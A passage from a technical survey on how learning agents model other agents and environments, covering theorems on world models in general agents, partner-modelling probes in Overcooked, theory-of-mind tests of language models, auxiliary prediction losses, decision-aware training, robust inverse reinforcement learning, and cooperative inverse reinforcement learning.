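The result does not hold for agents that only need to achieve goals decided by the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind gives no information about the size of any single transition probability.

Suppose the agent has to reach room B in one step and can pull either of two levers. It pulls the first whether the chances of success are 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1, so its choice shows at most that the first lever is no worse than the second. The proof uses the extreme case, in which all actions have identical effects and every choice is optimal. Any set of choices is therefore compatible with an environment where the actions make no difference, and the probability of reaching B there could be anything from 0 to 1.

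With longer goals, the questioner can ask about repeated uses of a single lever and vary the threshold, whereas with immediate goals it can only compare one lever with another. Similarly, an observer that cares only about winning the current round of a game needs to know which reply is best, but not by how much.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents with random policies, but only if δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, whatever p is. Its failure rate is therefore at most 0.5, although its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, so the questioner can look for the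 k at which the agent's more probable first action changes. The bound becomes

| p̂ − p | ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For p = 0.5 and N = 50, this gives 0.12 at δ = 0.1 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4. The corresponding bounds for a deterministic agent are 0.07 and 0.09.

The theorem also holds if the agent cannot fully see which state it is in, or even if it sees nothing at all. This is possible because these goals have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can act at random and will eventually have pulled the lever N times, so it needs to know p only for the first choice.

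Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere would not need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

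A third theorem needs only much simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. The error shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n for any fixed δ below 0.5.

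### Whether this covers models of other agents

Neither paper applies its theorem to a second agent, but one case follows if we treat that agent, the co-player, as part of the environment. We can do this when the co-player always uses the same policy and that policy depends only on the visible state. Murphy's formula for the transition probabilities that one player experiences averages over the other player's actions. An observer that achieves a wide range of goals alongside this co-player must represent these averaged probabilities.

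Knowing the combined probabilities may not give the observer a full model of the co-player. If the state records the co-player's last move, as it could in the guessing game, the observer has to know that the co-player chooses Left 60% of the time. But if two of the co-player's moves always have the same effect on the state, the observer can achieve every goal without knowing how often the co-player makes each one.

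Many of the opponents in repeated games violate the assumptions. The entries in this table are inferences from those assumptions, not published results.

| Co-player | Does a theorem apply? |
|---|---|
| Uses the same probabilities every round | Yes, if the state records its moves |
| Copies the observer's last move | Yes, if the state records that move |
| Cooperates until betrayed, then defects for ever | No, because nothing restores cooperation |
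| Uses fictitious play | No, because its counts keep growing and no state ever recurs |
| Switches between a few moods that the observer cannot see | Only Cifuentes's version, and only if the goals refer to the moods |

Where the assumptions hold, requiring an observer to achieve a wide range of goals could correct some of the false beliefs that survive in a self-confirming equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma example, an observer with a single objective always cooperated, so it never learned how its opponent would respond to a defection. It would need to know this if it also had to achieve goals such as "defect, then get the opponent to cooperate".

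The theorem may also help an observer learn what another agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent pursues each goal almost optimally according to its own model of the environment, an observer can recover that model by asking the same questions, whether or not the model is correct. The observer must be able to set the agent's goals and be sure that the agent pursues them, which is rarely possible with a person or an opponent. Even then, the recovered probabilities don't show which of two variables causes the other when both change in the same step, so the limits on predicting the agent after its environment changes still apply.

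### A cook that assigns its partner's work

No theorem guarantees that an observer will learn a model of its partner when it trains on one game with many partners. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup together. The observer was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory called the *hidden state* from one step to the next. Training rewarded it for delivering soup, with some early bonuses for useful steps such as putting onions in the pot, but not for predicting its partner.

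The partner used fixed, previously trained policies for two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. Its speed at each job varied between episodes because it had to wait between actions. During training, the delay was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, drawn separately for each job. The tests used delays of 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 steps. The observer could use an extra action to tell the partner which job to do, so the observer could make more soup if it worked out which job the partner did faster.

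Across five kitchen layouts, this observer scored higher than an observer trained with a single partner and higher than a network without memory. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. In another test, a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through an episode. Soup production recovered, and the observer moved the new partner to the other job.

To look for a model of the partner, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speed from the observer's hidden state. They used 20 episodes for each of 46 partners in each of the five layouts. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the observer gained experience with its partner.

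| How the observer trained | Accuracy of the probes |
|---|---|
| Varied partners, observer assigns the jobs | Highest |
| One partner, observer assigns the jobs | Intermediate |
| Varied partners, observer cannot assign the jobs | Lowest |

The observer that could not assign jobs trained with the full range of partners, but its hidden state contained less information about them than the hidden state of an observer that trained with only one partner. Knowing a partner's speed is less useful to an observer that cannot act on it.

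The observer's speed mattered for the same reason. In the main experiments, the observer had a delay of two steps. A faster observer learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the partner in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that the observer uses this information. The observer trained with a single partner had no need to tell partners apart, but the probes still worked on it to some extent. A memory that tracks how quickly soups appear will carry some information about the partner's speed even if the observer never uses it. An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a more complicated form.

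A stronger test would be to change the part of the hidden state that seems to encode speed and check whether the observer then assigns different jobs. Replacing the partner doesn't isolate the effect of that change, because it also changes everything the observer sees.

The comparison between observers has some weaknesses too. The observer that could not assign jobs had a partner that switched jobs halfway through, so the two observers saw different behaviour. The hidden state of an observer that assigns jobs may record its latest assignment, which would help a probe guess which job the partner is faster at. The probes were tested on new episodes with the same partners, and may not work for other partners. The researchers kept the best of five training runs for each layout, so the results don't show how reliably partner models emerge.

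In a further experiment, a "blind" observer could see only its own position, its orientation and whatever it was holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and some partners acted at random more often than others. With new partners, a blind observer trained on a variety of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. One trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and a network without memory delivered 1.08. Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence of a partner model, but the scores show only that the observer adapts. The test partners acted at random either at most 10% of the time or at least 90%, so the observer could have done this well by roughly telling good partners from bad ones.

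### Predicting a partner without using the prediction

An accurate model doesn't guarantee good performance either. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate two abilities in language models. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict another agent's actions, which they measure by the share of correct predictions. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to act well with that agent, which they measure by regret. They also calculate the regret a model would have if it always played the best response to its predictions.

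In the simplest test, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Random play has an average regret of 1 per round, because it scores 0 on average while the best reply scores 1 every time. The baseline is a simple learner that counts its partner's moves and starts without knowing the payoffs.

| System | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
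|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted its partner's moves almost as well as the comparison program did, but played little better than at random. The researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a correct prediction might not affect the move. They therefore added the prediction to the prompt for the move. With this change, Mixtral's predictions were 92% correct, and following them would have given a regret of 0.119, but its actual regret was 0.643.

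Llama-3 70B still did worse than the comparison program when it was given the partner's actual next move instead of a prediction. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. Llama-3 seemed to have difficulty reasoning about long prompts. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 0.767 with the second version of the prompt, but removing either the payoff table or the record of earlier rounds reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.25.

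### Acting well without predicting well

By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, played slightly better than the comparison program but predicted much worse. Acting on its predictions would have increased its regret sevenfold. Against a partner that never changes its move, a player can succeed by repeating whatever won the last round, without predicting anything. Riemer and colleagues do not establish whether the model did this.

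Such a rule would fail against a partner that copies the player's last move, because repeating a move then leads to a tie every time. Against partners that played this tit-for-tat style, the DeepSeek model's regret rose to 0.906 in rock-paper-scissors and from 0.121 to 4.789 in the prisoner's dilemma. But it did very well against a similar partner in Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. Its regret was 0.045, compared with 0.468 for the comparison program.

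Riemer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much a task requires a player to adapt. Their measure is the average regret from using the best response to one partner with another partner drawn at random. In rock-paper-scissors where each partner always plays the same move, the best response to Rock is Paper, which has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, for an average of 1 per round. In Overcooked, the value would probably be low for a fast observer, since it did well enough with a policy that ignored its partner. A high value shows that different partners require different responses, but not that the player needs an accurate prediction to find them.

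### Newer language models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems. In the test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made near-perfect choices once it had its opponent's true beliefs, which suggests that newer models can use accurate information about another player well.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on human conversations involving counselling, emotional support or persuasion. In one task, the models read part of a conversation and answered multiple-choice questions about a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust. Most were right at least 80% of the time. In the other task, they saw only a description of these mental states and chose which of four continuations followed. Most scored close to or below the 25% expected from guessing,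 but Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%. According to the paper, models also inferred mental states better than they predicted behaviour on two other benchmarks, SimpleToM and RecToM.

Yadav and colleagues call the second task functional theory of mind, but it requires a prediction rather than a good response, so it does not test the ability that Riemer and colleagues measured. Scores below 25% also suggest that the models were especially likely to choose some of the wrong options, which GPT-4o wrote. A human expert answered all 20 sampled questions correctly, so the task is possible. But most of the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro could reason internally. Weaker models scored up to 76 percentage points higher when given Gemini's reasoning, though reasoning that supports one option may give away the answer.

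## Training objectives that improve the agent model

An observer trained only on its own return learns no more about another agent than the task requires. Researchers have tried to get better models by changing the training objective, and the table compares five such designs. Most of the experiments measured return, so they don't establish how accurate the agent models are.

| Change to training | What it aims to improve | What the theory establishes | What the experiments measured |
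|---|---|---|---|
| Add a loss for predicting the other agent's actions | Predicted action probabilities | Only general facts about log loss | Return, and accuracy in one case |
| Fit only what the decision needs | Return | Enough different requirements leave only the true model | Mainly return |
| Train against every plausible reward function | Worst-case regret | The policy is acceptable under certain conditions | Return |
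| Penalise departures from human play | Strength among human players | Low regret on a modified payoff | Tournament results |
| Give the person and the observer the same reward | The observer's later return | Acting optimally can be a poor way to teach | Regret, KL distance and norm distance |

### A loss for predicting actions

The most direct change is to add a second term to the training loss:

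L = L_return + λ · L_prediction, where L_prediction = −(1/M) Σ ln p̂(a_j).

L_return is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the return rises. L_prediction, weighted by λ, is the log loss of the observer's model. The sum covers M recorded actions of the other agent, and p̂(a_j) is the probability the model gave to action a_j.

In the guessing game, models that gave Left a probability of 0.6 and 0.99 both earned 0.6 a round. If L_return is minus the return and λ is 0.1, the combined loss is −0.53 for the exact model and −0.42 for the other. Any positive λ would give the exact model the lower loss. The size of λ matters when one network with limited capacity has to both predict the opponent and choose actions. A large λ makes the network use capacity on habits of the opponent that don't affect the return, while a small one leaves the model imprecise.

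A low prediction loss limits the model's error. If there are two actions and the average log loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, Pinsker's inequality implies that the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities is at most ε/2. This bound applies only to the situations in the data. Only different data, such as data from more varied partners, can correct errors elsewhere.

### From higher returns to measured accuracy

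*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) combines a network that estimates the return of each action with one that summarises the opponent's past behaviour. In the basic version, λ, the weight on predicting the opponent, is zero because the researchers wanted the best reward rather than an accurate simulation of the opponent. In other versions, the opponent network is also trained to predict the opponent's behaviour or type.

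They tried two ways of joining the networks. One feeds both outputs into the final layers. The other, a *mixture of experts*, makes several estimates of each action's return and uses the opponent network to weight them.

One test was a grid version of soccer against a program that chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. The other was quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players gain 10 points for answering correctly before their opponent and lose 5 for a wrong answer. The quiz bowl opponents were records of human players. The table shows average rewards.

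| Observer | Soccer | Soccer, with action prediction | Quiz bowl | Quiz bowl, with prediction of when the opponent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent network | 0.616 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Joined outputs | 0.660 | 0.672 | 1.04 | 1.34 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.675 | 0.664 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

The opponent network helped in every case, but the prediction loss helped only the simpler design. He and colleagues suggest that the experts had already learned to group opponents in a way that suited choosing actions, and that the labels did not match those groups. The study measured only performance in the games, so it did not show how accurate either design's predictions were.

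Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested different settings of the weight λ in a task where the observer and a teammate had to carry an object to a goal. They fixed λ at 0.1 or 0.5, or started it at 1 and let it decay towards zero at different speeds. The choice made little difference with a hesitant teammate that moved partly at random. With a stubborn teammate that preferred a certain path, a fixed λ of 0.1 or the fastest decay worked best. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suspect that the stubborn teammate was easy to predict, so training could focus on the network's own policy.

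Hernandez-Leal and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in a small version of Pommerman, a game in which players try to bomb each other. Observers trained with the prediction loss earned more reward than observers trained with the same algorithm without it, and they learned to block the opponent's path so that the opponent stood in the flames. The researchers credit accurate modelling for these results, but they report only rewards, not accuracy, and they chose λ by its effect on reward. If λ decays to zero, the prediction loss eventually stops correcting the model, so a high return at the end of training is even weaker evidence of accuracy.

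In 2021, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured both scores. Their system, LIAM, has an *encoder* that turns the observer's own observations and actions so far into a summary z_t. A *decoder* then tries to reconstruct what the other agent saw (o_t) and did (a_t) at that step. Over an episode of H steps, the loss is

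L = (1/H) Σ [ (ô(z_t) − o_t)² − ln p̂(a_t | z_t) ].

Training LIAM requires records of the other agent's observations and actions, but during play the observer uses only the encoder and its own observations. The reinforcement learning loss does not adjust the encoder, so the policy can use the encoder's summary but cannot change it to raise the return. LIAM therefore needs no weight λ to balance return against prediction.

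Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. LIAM's returns were closer to those of an observer that could see the other agents' observations and actions during play than to those of an observer with memory but no prediction loss.

In one of the games, each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only the other agent can see that colour. After ten steps, LIAM's decoder predicted both the other agent's action and the observer's own colour correctly more than 90% of the time. In one episode, a red observer misidentified its colour as blue at step 7 and headed for the wrong landmark. It kept sending different messages, observed how the other agent reacted, and changed course after about ten steps. Action predictions were less accurate in the other two games, where the observer sometimes lost sight of the other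 agents.

This accuracy is better evidence about the model than a high return, but it counts only correct guesses, so it would give the same score to the 0.6 and 0.99 models in the guessing game. The other agents also came from the same ten policies that LIAM had trained with. Papoudakis and colleagues add that if the other agent's actions do not affect what the observer sees, LIAM can learn only an average over the possible behaviours.

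The 2026 experiments by Petran and Edelkamp and by Xie and colleagues show that training an agent to predict its opponent can raise the return even when the gain does not come from accurate prediction, which is a reason to measure both prediction accuracy and return.

### Fitting only what the decision needs

*Decision-aware* training, by contrast, scores a model only by the decisions it leads to and does not penalize its other errors. In the basic version of He and colleagues' system, for example, the opponent network is trained only through the return.

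Most of this research concerns models of the environment, but an opponent with a fixed policy can count as part of the environment. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and sorted the methods into four categories.

| Category | How training changes |
|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Reweights the data or the simulated returns to correct for outdated policies and model errors |
| Control as inference | Derives the objectives for the model and the policy from a single probabilistic problem, in which good outcomes count as evidence |
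| Value equivalence | Asks the model to predict the right future returns instead of the right next states |
| Differentiable planning | Makes planning part of the network, so that training can adjust the model to improve the final decision |

In value equivalence, let V(s′) be the return the observer can expect from the next state s′. The loss penalises

| E_true[V(s′)] − E_model[V(s′)] |,

so the model may give the wrong probabilities as long as the average value is right. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock with probability 0.5 and Paper and Scissors with probability 0.25 each. An observer that always plays Paper earns P(Rock) − P(Scissors), or 0.25 a round. A model with probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives the same figure, so it has no loss at all.

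This model fails when the observer uses it to evaluate another move. It predicts that Scissors would gain 0.5, but Scissors would actually lose 0.25. Requiring the right value for Rock as well leaves only the true probabilities. Wei and colleagues describe a general version of this result, by Grimm and colleagues, in which the set of equivalent models shrinks to only the true one as the list of policies and value functions grows. An observer that has to achieve a wide range of goals needs an accurate model for a similar reason.

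### How a less accurate model can earn more

There would be no reason to sacrifice accuracy if a model could represent everything exactly, but real models have limited capacity. Suppose the opponent in the guessing game faces two equally common situations, and plays Left with probability 0.7 in situation A and 0.95 in situation B. The observer's model is too small to tell the situations apart, so it has to use one probability for both. In B, a correct guess of Left pays 1 and a correct guess of Right pays 3. In A, these payoffs are 10 and 30.

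| Model's probability of Left | Log loss (nats) | Return a round | Return if A's payoffs were no larger than B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.825 (most accurate) | 0.46 | 3.98 | 0.825 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 4.58 | 0.525 |

As before, the observer guesses Right when the probability of Left is below 0.75. The most accurate model leads it to guess Left every time. Decision-aware training would select a model that gives Left a probability of 0.70, which leads the observer to guess correctly in the high-stakes situation. If the stakes then became equal, the observer would earn much less with this model than with the most accurate one.

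The experiments that Wei and colleagues review are consistent with this. One value-based method found solutions similar to those from ordinary maximum-likelihood training when the networks were large, but did better when they had fewer layers or when the data contained distracting details. However, another method handled irrelevant details much better in a simple control problem but had no such advantage on simulated robots.

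Some methods bias the model in a particular direction. In Eysenbach and colleagues' work on control as inference, the learned model tended to make goals appear closer than they were, which helped the policy learn when rewards were rare. An opponent model with the same bias might make a partner seem more helpful than it is, which can also raise the return, as in Swamy and colleagues' driving task.

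Wei and colleagues point out that these biases make a model harder to reuse and correct. If an engineer fixes one wrong prediction, the model's value estimates may get worse. Adding an ordinary prediction loss makes the true model easier to identify, but the designer must then choose how to weight the two aims, as with λ.

Training on many tasks should also improve the model in theory, and Wei and colleagues cite simulations by Berke and colleagues that support this. The evidence from larger systems is mixed. Hansen and colleagues found that a system trained on 80 tasks did almost twice as well on new tasks after fine-tuning, but they did not examine its model's accuracy. Karkus and colleagues found that training on several tasks did not make their models more accurate, though the models remained useful.

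### Training against every plausible reward function

In IRL, the observer can also make its policy robust without deciding which reward function is right. Suppose a driver stays in the right lane on a road where only that lane has a view of the river. The observer can't tell whether the driver likes the lane or the view, but now has to choose a route for this driver on a different road.

| Route | Return if the driver likes the right lane | Return if the driver likes the view |
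|---|---|---|
| Right lane, no view | 1 | 0 |
| Left lane, with a view | 0 | 1 |
| Right lane and a view for most of the way | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An observer that settles on one explanation will choose one of the first two routes and may lose 1. The third route loses 0.2 under either explanation, so the observer can take it without finding out what the driver likes.

PAGAR, a method by Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies this idea to a large set of reward functions. Let U_r(π) be the return of a policy π under reward function r, and U_r(E) the return of the demonstrations. The candidates are all the reward functions for which

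U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π) ≥ δ.

The threshold δ is zero or negative, so −δ is the largest amount by which the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy. PAGAR then looks for a *protagonist* policy π_P that solves

min over π_P of max over r of [ max over π_A of U_r(π_A) − U_r(π_P) ].

The *antagonist* π_A is the best policy for r, so the bracket is the protagonist's regret. Training alternates between improving the two policies and searching for the candidate that makes the protagonist's regret largest. A reward of zero everywhere is always a candidate, but it does no harm here because every policy has zero regret under it.

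The guarantee assumes that a task divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function is *aligned* with the task if every acceptable policy earns more reward than every unacceptable one.

1. Take the policy whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrations, at a distance W. If L limits how fast the return under r can change with behaviour, this policy earns at most L·W less than the demonstrations.
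2. The demonstrations earn at most −δ less than the best policy, so this policy's regret is at most L·W − δ.
3. PAGAR's protagonist has the smallest worst-case regret of any policy. Its regret under every candidate is therefore at most the largest value of L·W − δ.
4. If the lowest acceptable return under an aligned candidate is further than this below the best return, the protagonist is acceptable.

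For example, if the best return under an aligned candidate is 100, the lowest acceptable return is 80 and L·W − δ never exceeds 8, the protagonist earns at least 92. The published theorem has stricter conditions, which also concern how well high returns under the aligned candidates match the task's own ranking of policies. Zhou and Li expect the conditions to hold more easily for tasks that an agent either completes or fails, such as reaching a target.

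The observer cannot check these conditions, because it doesn't know which candidates are aligned. The set may contain no aligned reward function if δ is too close to zero, or so many reward functions that no policy does well under all of them if δ is too low. If a road offered only the first two routes, the observer's best option would be to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 0.5. Zhou and Li treat the threshold δ as a setting to adjust by trial.

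To test transfer, they collected ten demonstrations in a simple maze and then trained policies in three different mazes, where they report that PAGAR outperformed three imitation methods. They call this setting zero-shot, although the policies did train in the new mazes, just without new demonstrations. In a separate test without exploration, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score on three of four simulated robots, for example from 80.8 to 92.9 on Half-Cheetah, and left the fourth unchanged.

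All these scores are returns under the environment's own reward, and they don't show whether PAGAR recovered that reward. PAGAR's search favours whichever candidate reward function exposes the protagonist's largest weakness, so the one it ends training with need not be the most likely explanation of the demonstrations.

### Staying close to human play

An observer with human partners also has to know their conventions. An agent that learns to drive only among copies of itself may settle on the left side of the road, which works until it meets people who drive on the right. More training with copies of itself will not reveal the problem.

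*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this in a version of Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, where players cannot exchange messages. The method starts from a policy τ that imitates human players and penalises the agent for deviating from it. For a single decision, a KL penalty with weight λ works as it does for language models, with τ as the reference policy and the value of each move as the reward.

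Suppose people choose three moves with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the moves are worth 0, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Weight λ | Agent's probabilities | Expected value | Log loss as a prediction of human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.65, 0.28, 0.06 | 0.076 | 0.751 |
| 0.1 | 0.20, 0.52, 0.28 | 0.189 | 1.363 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.300 | Infinite |

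The agent gives up at most λ ln(1/τ(a*)) in value, because it could always play the best move a* and incur a penalty of that size. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 0.30 and the actual loss is 0.11. The KL divergence between the agent's policy and the imitation policy τ is at most the range of values divided by λ. This keeps the agent close to the imitation policy, but it keeps the agent close to real people only if the imitation is accurate.

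In the table the imitation is exact, so any shift towards better moves makes the predictions worse. When the imitation is imperfect, such a shift could improve them. If people in unusual positions find good moves more often than the imitation policy predicts, a policy that gives some weight to value will predict their moves better.

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that their planning algorithm has no regret under a modified payoff. They extend it to self-play, where it produces a model of human play and an agent that responds to that model at the same time. Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Both scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

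The result is strong evidence that the agents play well among people. Neither the tournament scores nor the proof, which concerns regret, shows how accurately the agents predicted human moves.

### Demonstrations that teach

In all these designs, the other agent behaves as it would if nobody were learning from it. A person who wants the observer to succeed can instead choose more informative actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the parameter θ that determines this reward, but both know how likely each value of θ is. The shared reward gives the person a reason to act in ways that reveal θ and the robot a reason to learn it, without a separate loss for either behavior.

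In the main example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and any θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

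The person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), because 1 + 50 is then more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that the optimal demonstration can differ from the optimal action. The table adds a third rule, which divides the range of θ equally.

| When the person makes one of each | Mean squared error of the robot's estimate of θ | Average total reward |
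|---|---|---|
| Only at θ = 0.5 (ignores the robot) | 0.021 | 69.0 |
| θ between 0.45 and 0.55 (optimal) | 0.015 | 69.3 |
| θ between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.009 | 68.1 |

Teaching improves both scores compared with ignoring the robot, but the rule that gives the robot its most accurate estimate earns the least. For example, at θ = 0.4 that rule leads the robot to make 50 of each, although 90 staples would be worth more. Sharing a reward leads the person to give the robot just the information its decision requires.

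Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulated experiment in which the robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then had to act from a random starting point. The reward depended on 3 or 10 features of the position, and they tested 500 sets of weights. One simulated demonstrator maximised its own reward. It went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. The other picked a path τ that maximised

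φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets the importance of teaching. In the example they illustrate, this demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

The teaching demonstrations led to lower regret, KL distance and ℓ2 distance, so they improved the estimated reward function as well as the policy. The three measures were only weakly related, so it makes sense to report all of them. But the demonstrator was a program that knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this well.

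### What the observer still has to assume

A cooperative robot still needs a model of how the demonstrator behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the demonstrator was in the robot's model, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. The robot learned nothing from the demonstration if it modelled the behaviour as random, and if it modelled the behaviour as perfect, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best path.

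The robot must also know whether the person is teaching. If it assumes teaching and sees two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.45, but a person who was not thinking about the robot might have made the same choice with θ at 0.49. The optimal pair of policies assumes that the two can agree on a plan before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in reality and leave to future work how two independent agents come to coordinate.

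Even when a person and a robot share a reward, a demonstration can have more than one meaning. Suppose the person makes two staples to ask for paperclips and two paperclips to ask for staples, and the robot understands this. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, because the person's two items add far less to the reward than the robot's 90. But if the person makes the item they want while the robot assumes the reversed code, the robot makes 90 of the item the person likes less.
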